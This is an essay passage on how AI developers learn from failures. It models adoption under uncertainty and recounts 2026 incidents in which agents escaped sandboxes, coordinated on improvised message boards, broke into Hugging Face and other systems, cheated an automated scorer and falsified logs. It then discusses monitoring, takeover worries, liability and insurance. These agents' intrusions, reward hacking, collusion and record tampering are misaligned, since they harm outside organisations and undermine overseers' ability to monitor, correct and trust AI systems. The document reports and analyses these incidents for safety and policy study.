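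They also find that faster improvement can justify slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In the example, if gains and damages grew by 3% a year instead of 1%, permanent damage would be worth $250 billion. The industry would have to wait until the probability of danger fell to 8%, which would take almost 11 years. Firms left to themselves would adopt too early, because other people bear part of the damage. A single tax on all use of the technology would help but generally wouldn't be enough, because the damage differs between industries.

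### Gans on learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans instead assumes that people discover harms by using the technology. They then learn nothing by waiting, so in the example the probability of danger would stay at 20% for as long as everyone waited.

Suppose there are ten similar industries, and use in one of them reveals the danger at the same rate as before. That industry expects to lose $0.25 billion in the first year and about a third of a billion in total before the probability reaches 16%. If no disaster has occurred by then, all ten can adopt at a profit. Without the trial, each industry would face the same $1.25 billion expected cost every year and never adopt. Learning through use therefore generally favours faster adoption, and Gans finds the case stronger if people can reverse adoption.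 If the chance of being stuck were 10% instead of 50%, the expected cost of a year's use would be only $0.25 billion, and every industry should adopt at once.

The two models give different results mainly because knowledge grows with time in one and with use in the other. AI developers learn in both ways. They can study an AI model in a sealed environment while nobody else uses it, but how badly Epic's sepsis tool worked became clear only after hospitals used it.

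Gans's argument is much weaker near the danger point. In the example, the trial risks only one industry, and the other nine can act on bad news. If a failing system could take control of all ten, the bad news would come too late to act on. An uneventful trial could still reassure people, but a system waiting for a better opportunity would also produce an uneventful trial.

His model also describes using a technology rather than developing a stronger one. People could use today's AI systems widely, find more of their faults, and delay the next systems until they had fixed those faults. That would fit more lessons into each doubling, although revenue from wide use also helps pay for the next systems.

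## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 taught

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests or training without being told to. The known damage was small. Kokotajlo had doubted that people would see such frightening but survivable failures, so these incidents are the best test so far of whether developers learn from them. The most detailed records are of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share AI models.

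### Two months of near misses

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with little or no access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible, because it relied on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to break into a service that supplied software to the sandboxes, but failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet.

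A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around then, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and identified the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access. It took the service offline, cancelled their credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

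Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. People or their tools noticed something wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, so detection was not the main problem. The late May sighting didn't lead to a wider response. In July the engineers repaired a security flaw in one service but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for a way around any task they couldn't do, so the repair lasted about a day of testing.

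### The attack and its discovery

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed linked to such tests, according to Hugging Face's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

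Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

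By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and an alert about unusual activity there finally led to a full investigation. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public a day after making that connection, but eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents using the message board. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI added on 28 July that the agents had got into accounts on four other services.

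### Why the agents did it

The first explanation of the attack on Hugging Face was partly wrong. Most of the agents that attacked it were looking for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Hugging Face's investigators had believed that the agents wanted the solutions to their test, and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had assumed the same. But the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, and they expected the scorer to check that they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. A developer who accepted the first explanation might have hidden the solutions more carefully, which would have done little to stop agents from trying to deceive a scorer.

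OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four causes: agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Its figures on impossible tasks cover the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

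Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model behind most of the attack. This is a more specific diagnosis than Soares and Yudkowsky thought AI developers could make. Like OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o, however, it traces the conduct only as far as the training.

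Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. One recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

### What the outside investigators could ask

METR's team of three, including one person from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them, and found that these agents made mistakes. The team and OpenAI had agreed in advance which questions the team would investigate. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents involved in it would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

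METR itself considers most of these questions essential. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a full inquiry, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, judge whether the developer's countermeasures dealt with the causes, and might take months. METR also acknowledges that it thought about future access while drafting and editing its report, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. Air crash investigators don't depend on airlines to invite them back, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online copy of the report, called for AI investigators to have similar access and editorial independence, by law if companies don't offer it.

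### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI ran these tests without some safeguards it already had in its products. With its usual product software and instructions, agents were up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and sometimes more than that. OpenAI also had monitors that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they weren't running. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this attack to help its monitors recognise such behaviour.

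OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It is isolating sandboxes more strictly and training agents to ask for help or stop when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI announced these changes on 26 August, exactly three months after agents first reached the internet. That is half the six-month fix cycle in the earlier worked example, but some of the changes were unfinished and they covered only OpenAI.

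California alleges that less than four weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to the state's account in IBTimes UK. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, OpenAI had cut the time to notice an escape from weeks to minutes, but stopping the agent still depended on people, who took four times as long as the new limit for severe alerts. OpenAI may not have classed this alert as severe.

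### Other incidents and other companies

OpenAI's investigation kept finding more cases. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported one in which agents had taken over a wiki forum, much as they had taken over OpenAI's software service. OpenAI also admitted that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and accessed US government websites, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026).

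Other companies had the problem too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and that a malicious software package made by one model had run on 15 systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised behaviour by agents in its own cybersecurity tests, and METR cites that report as evidence that agents from other companies had also improvised message boards.

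| When | What happened | How it came to light | Cause or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest case | Anthropic blamed badly configured tests and suspended some testing and training. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September |
| June | An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, the Medicare portal | OpenAI admitted it after the Hugging Face attack, so at least three weeks later | California cites intrusions into Australian government sites in its lawsuit |
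| July | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it within days, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | OpenAI blamed impossible tasks, rewarded cheating and missing safeguards. It expanded monitoring, but another agent escaped in September |
| August | Agents acted without authorisation in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | The institute published its own report the same month | METR notes that the improvised message boards resembled those at OpenAI |
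| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI detected it within minutes and disclosed it within days | OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models |
| By November | Meta's systems hacked into places they shouldn't have | Meta found and disclosed it, as NPR reports | The White House had by then organised a voluntary agreement among the main developers |

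Faster sharing might have helped, judging by the dates. If Anthropic had noticed and published its earliest breach in April, OpenAI could have checked its sandboxes before an agent left the first note there in May. United missed a similar chance before the TWA crash of 1974, when it did not share a warning with other airlines.

### The pauses

The incidents led developers to delay work they had strong commercial reasons to continue. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, one kind of training for the models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

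After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Inc. Russia has since mentioned reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, is also delayed, but OpenAI has not confirmed any link with the incidents.

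If the learning view is right, we would expect developers to withhold a finished product because of how it behaves in tests, as one did. But the pauses with a known length were short. If AI capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause sets a developer back by about an eighth of a doubling. Engineers can repair a sandbox in that time, but it is too short for the months-long inquiry METR had in mind.

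### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's safety tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

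NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot with Apollo much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Apollo can study only the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, and can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

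In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the arrangement doesn't fulfil the pledge. He worries that OpenAI may be retreating from the pledge, because the company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House agreement and didn't mention what Altman had said.

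The terms do protect the evaluators in some ways. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Employees may still hesitate to talk. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, a Ukrainian news article, reports that OpenAI had dismissed several researchers for passing confidential information to METR. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, that would be nearly the opposite of the leniency that encourages pilots to report their mistakes. The state sued on the day OpenAI signed the agreements, seeking financial penalties and a court order requiring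 OpenAI to change its conduct. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

### Counting the incidents

Nobody has a reliable total of AI agent incidents for 2026. California claims that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told state investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If so, the public knew of about a third at most. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two larger numbers can both be right, because one loss of control can affect many organisations or none.

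The AI Incident Database would add little precision. It groups news reports about the same event into one incident, so 700 agents attacking Hugging Face would count the same as a single helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Because it relies on news reports, it also omits near misses that companies don't publish. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have been one of the year's most useful near misses for other developers to study, but it became public only after the attack it might have prevented.

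This dependence distorts trends too. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year, and journalists cover 5% of them in the first year but 15% in the second, after a dramatic attack. The database would add 50 cases and then 150, although AI had become no more dangerous. If incidents doubled to 2,000 in the third year but coverage fell back to 5%, the database would add only 100 cases, suggesting an improvement. Company figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI found more incidents partly because it started searching old records with better monitors, so a rising count may mean the company is learning.

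*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts that the database seldom has enough technical detail to help engineers avoid a particular fault. In a rare exception it mentions, a researcher used public reports to identify 24 sources of risk in the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash, but he could draw on official transport investigations, which most AI incidents never receive.

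Richards and colleagues used the database to study how people respond to harm. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents, of which only 48 had a recorded formal response. Editors began recording responses only in 2023, but even among incidents added since then, the share was 5.8%. Knowing who was responsible didn't lead to greater accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people led to the greatest demand for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users do.

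The Hugging Face case fits the last of these findings, since the victim was a well-known technology company and OpenAI responded with long reports and an outside investigation. It is an exception to the first, because a large developer admitted responsibility and gave a detailed explanation. OpenAI's response may be unusual even for an incident that the public hears about.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

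OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Some writers on AI risk have listed eight conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action. It must be likely to occur and come early enough. People must experience it as visceral, sudden and unexpected, attribute it to AI, and turn against further AI development as a result. A suitable policy must also be ready.

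The attack met the first condition, because it happened. It was also early enough unless the danger point is very close. The attack was unusually easy to attribute. Hugging Face blamed an AI agent before it knew whose agent it was, and OpenAI confirmed this five days later. A pandemic that began with AI's help would be much harder to attribute. Scientists might never establish where the pathogen came from, and an AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them.

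The event was less visceral, because hardly anyone outside the two companies felt its effects. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and people queued for petrol. The public noticed that attack far more than technically cleverer ones that had briefly cut off electricity in Ukraine. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, but people learned about the wider problem gradually between July and November, which gave them time to get used to it.

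People disagreed about whether the incident was unexpected. Although Cotra studies AI risk professionally, several things surprised her, including the number of agents and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. One reader replied that they hadn't found it surprising at all.

The backlash has been mixed. California sued, but OpenAI concluded in its technical report that organisations need to use AI more to defend themselves against agents like these. People can therefore treat the same attack as a reason to restrict AI or to buy more of it. On policy, METR had published its plan for independent investigations on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. This seems to have helped, because six of the seven questions in the investigation closely matched ones in the plan. But METR had no legal power to insist on the rest of its plan.

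### The comparison with COVID-19

COVID-19 met several of these conditions far more strongly as a warning about pandemics. It killed tens of millions of people and disrupted nearly everyone's life. Yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic by stockpiling protective equipment, planning vaccine distribution, monitoring sewage for new pathogens or fitting buildings with ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs. They also left much of the riskiest virus research unrestricted, as Soares and Yudkowsky complain.

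The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than a pandemic, yet OpenAI began changing its safeguards within days. The amount of harm therefore seems a poor guide to how much people will do afterwards. It probably mattered more that OpenAI knew its own systems were responsible, could change them without anyone else's consent, and would be blamed if it happened again. Nobody is in that position after a pandemic of disputed origin. Preventing another pandemic costs governments money now, and the benefits may come decades later, when different people are in office.

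If this is right, AI developers will learn best from failures they can trace to their own systems and repair themselves, and least where safety depends on every developer accepting the same burden. The White House agreement that the main American developers signed in September is a step towards common standards, but as NPR points out, it isn't binding.

### Agents that made no secret of it

The incidents support the learning view in one important respect, because dangerous behaviour appeared in systems that people could still stop. Kokotajlo had thought that systems able to frighten people would probably wait before acting, but these agents acted at once, and only to get a better test score. Within a few months, OpenAI found plausible causes, changed its procedures and gave up some commercial advantage.

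But the July repair failed within days, and even the more thorough changes of August didn't prevent another escape. People also learned little from the incidents about systems that hide their aims, because these agents mostly weren't hiding from people. OpenAI reports that the agents wrote very openly about their deceptions in their reasoning and were trying to fool the automated scorer, with little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

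The agents' openness makes OpenAI's slow reaction more worrying. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages and files a day on OpenAI's own infrastructure, yet OpenAI didn't recognise what they were doing until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Many agents working together produce plenty of evidence, but it helps only if somebody is looking at it.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, fairly obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, apparently made to test a way of fooling the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but Cotra reports that the agents did alter some of the logs her team was reading. The two accounts may refer to different logs. Even if so, a method developed to fool a scorer could also mislead a human investigator.

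OpenAI's new defences rely heavily on agents continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that the wrong kind of training can stop agents from doing this. OpenAI also plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more widely during training, which could teach agents to hide the behaviour instead of avoiding it, a risk Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem.

Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack went more than half of the way from the cheating people had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and she isn't sure people will get another warning this clear. Nobody can measure the distance to takeover, so "half" is only her impression. One commenter doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open so soon. Another took her to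 be predicting only the hidden operation within six months, with a takeover possibly following later. A third suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. That seems to fit most of the evidence, but it is harder to explain in this way why the agents were willing to sacrifice their own results for the group.

Apollo's work at OpenAI is a more direct attempt to learn about concealment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months at this work. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried while OpenAI used them internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. But researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*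 (2026) warn that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

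## Making near misses costly through liability, insurance and reporting

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little measurable damage. If OpenAI had to pay only for that damage, the bill would hardly affect how it tests its next model, even though a similar failure in a stronger model might do far more harm. Some economists and lawyers therefore want to charge developers for the harm an accident could have caused. This would give a firm a financial reason to fix a fault before it hurts many people.

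### Why a firm pays for only part of a catastrophe

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $500 billion on average. But it would save the firm only $5 billion, so a firm that considered only its own finances wouldn't buy it.

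The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a firm, a larger one would cost it nothing more. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he adds that nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stopped the courts from working. He understands that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

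The people who run AI firms would die in an extinction too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but Weil thinks it isn't nearly enough. He imagines a firm with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected cost to the world is $80 billion. That is more than the firm's expected gain of $50 billion, but the firm would still want to go ahead.

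Even after a survivable accident, American victims may struggle to win damages. In a negligence case they usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that the firm failed to take, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Courts also don't ask whether the firm should have released the system at all, just as they don't ask whether a driver who hit a pedestrian needed to make the trip. Weil and the economist Robin Hanson favour strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

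### Hanson's foom liability

Hanson has long argued that competition and law can keep AI in check, as they do powerful firms and people. He is less worried than many people about "foom", in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until it can overpower everyone. In *Foom Liability* he proposes a policy that should help a lot if this risk is high and do little harm if it is low.

He notes that the foom story is very specific. The system has to make an unusually large discovery, change its values, hide this from its owners and then defeat them. For every future in which all of this happens, he expects many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. If firms had to pay more for closer misses, their efforts to avoid these would also make the catastrophe less likely. Hanson's formula for the damages is

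D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier above one. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
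- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Hanson doesn't give values for M and F. Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and an accident does $2 million of harm. The firm owes $3 million if the accident meets none of the eight conditions, $243 million if it meets four, and about $19.7 billion if it meets all eight. Because M is above zero, an accident that meets four conditions would cost the firm $81 million even if it did almost no harm.

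A court applying this formula to the Hugging Face attack might count four conditions: agency, deception, poor monitoring and theft. It might add a fifth for the model's wide range of abilities, and a sixth if it thought the agents had fought OpenAI for control. If the attack did $2 million of harm, the award would range from $243 million with four conditions to about $2.2 billion with six. Weil makes a similar criticism on AXRP. He says Hanson wanted a formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but many of the conditions are matters of degree. Weil also sees no good reason to weight them all equally.

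Yudkowsky, who seldom praises AI policies, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A response, also called *Foom Liability*, favors the scheme over a pause, though its writer at first thought it would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI. The response proposes that the most ambitious developers carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

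### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil tries to measure the risk directly instead of counting warning signs. Whenever a firm's system causes a harm small enough for a court to deal with, Weil would use punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation, to charge the firm for the related uninsurable harm it risked.

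His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and the firm could not have been sure that it would do so only on this scale. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates each patient's share of the punitive damages as

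S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

Here N is the expected uninsurable harm, which differs from its meaning in Hanson's formula. C_P is the patient's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the firm should have expected. The last fraction compares how much preventing this patient's injury would reduce the uninsurable risk with the average reduction for all compensable injuries.

Suppose the firm took a one-in-a-million risk of causing extinction, so N is $80 billion. The firm was also certain to cause $100 million of compensable harm, and one patient's share is $500,000, or 0.5%. If preventing that patient's injury would have reduced the extinction risk by an average amount, the patient receives 0.5% of $80 billion, or $400 million. If it would have reduced the risk by a fifth as much, the patient receives $80 million.

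### Estimating a risk that never came true

A jury would have to decide what chance of extinction a reasonable person should have estimated when the firm released the system. The award would be ten times larger if the jury chose one in a million rather than one in ten million. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and thinks the developer's incentives will be about right as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that the difficulty of estimating the risk isn't unique to liability. That seems right, since regulators who set safety rules also need some idea of how large the risk is, but they can require a sensible precaution without agreeing on a number.

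The formula also fails if the risk is high. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, the expected harm exceeds the value of a $1 trillion firm once the chance of extinction is above one in 80,000. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. If 100 systems shared that risk equally, each developer would owe $24 trillion per system. The threat of bankruptcy after a near miss would still be a far stronger deterrent than most developers face now, but the penalty would be the same for a dangerous system as for an extremely dangerous one.

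Existing law is another obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and have never based them on injuries that didn't happen. On AXRP, Weil says that judges are unlikely to change this on their own and that legislation is more promising. A law could also influence developers before the first accident, which would matter if AI improved too quickly for courts to decide cases in time.

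California is trying another approach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the attorney general says the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" from the way OpenAI chose to test its models. The state can bring this case without showing that anyone suffered a large loss. But the Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend mainly on how the court counted violations and very little on how much worse the attack could have been.

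### When no small accident comes first

Both proposals assume that a dangerous system will probably cause a small accident before a large one. If it doesn't, nobody ever makes its developer pay. In the clinical trial example, the firm was certain to harm some patients. If the chance of harming them had been only 10%, the firm would have had to pay $800 billion after the accident for its expected payment to equal the $80 billion of expected harm. If the chance had been below 8%, even a $1 trillion firm couldn't have paid enough.

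Weil's formula makes this correction if C_T is the harm the firm should have expected in advance. But he suggests that in practice courts could use the harm the system actually caused. The award would then stay at $80 billion, and a firm with a 10% chance of causing an accident would expect to pay only $8 billion.

Weil accepts much of this objection. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says his framework wouldn't work very well if developers expected few warning shots, and he worries that they might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. The last fraction in his formula is meant to limit this by concentrating damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. A developer who prevents half of its accidents without reducing that risk still owes the same total punitive damages. But one who prevents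 all of them owes nothing, so the formula greatly rewards making a system that never misbehaves visibly. A developer might earn that reward without making the system safe, as in Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem.

Hanson answers the objection by saying that near misses should be common. He is probably right about clumsy agents like those of 2026, but treacherous systems would try to avoid them. Liability is therefore most useful against dangers where learning from small accidents already works fairly well, and it could speed up that learning.

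### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their systems become more capable. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it might be more careful than a developer whose managers don't believe in AI catastrophe. But many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI.

*The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 the company that writes standard wording for most American business insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest of these removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, according to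 National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Insurers don't have to use this wording, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) says traditional policies still cover many AI losses, such as accidents involving self-driving vehicles.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla tests a customer's models before it agrees to cover them, and won't cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. It also reports that insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, says the developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

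One reason is that many claims could arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of making a $10 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the firms' failures are independent, it will pay more than $200 million less than once every 500 years. But if all the firms use the same AI model and fail only when it does, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer with $1 billion in reserve could survive only if the failures were independent. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a single widely used model.

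An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, just as a firm's loss stops at bankruptcy, so even a willing insurer has little reason to study the worst outcomes. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the accident costs $50 million or $50 trillion. A developer can learn something about ordinary accidents from the premium, and the insurer's tests may find faults that the developer missed. But the premium depends on the chance of reaching the limit, and hardly at all on how much damage an accident might do beyond it.

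The cost of an accident may also fall on the wrong company. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, says that a business in Hugging Face's position could probably still claim on its cyber insurance, because few such policies exclude attacks by AI. It is less clear that the developer's own policies would cover its liability to the victim. If victims' insurers pay and don't recover the money from developers, premiums will rise for potential victims, while the developers, who are able to fix the agents, will pay nothing extra.

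### Nuclear liability and a government insurer

The Price-Anderson Act has governed the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. This is a large sum compared with AI insurance, but Japan has paid several times as much in compensation for the Fukushima accident.

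Sharing the cost of an accident gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, though they also feared stricter regulation and public hostility. Lawfare has published a similar proposal for "shared residual liability" among the leading AI firms. If five firms worth $1 trillion each had to cover the $100 trillion disaster together, their combined expected payment would be $50 billion, compared with $10 billion for one firm alone. That is still only 5% of the expected harm, but each firm would have a financial reason to monitor the other four.

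Price-Anderson also shows how a badly designed charge can fail to encourage safety. The government used to sell nuclear operators extra protection for a fee based on each plant's maximum power. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, observes that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running an existing one more carefully.

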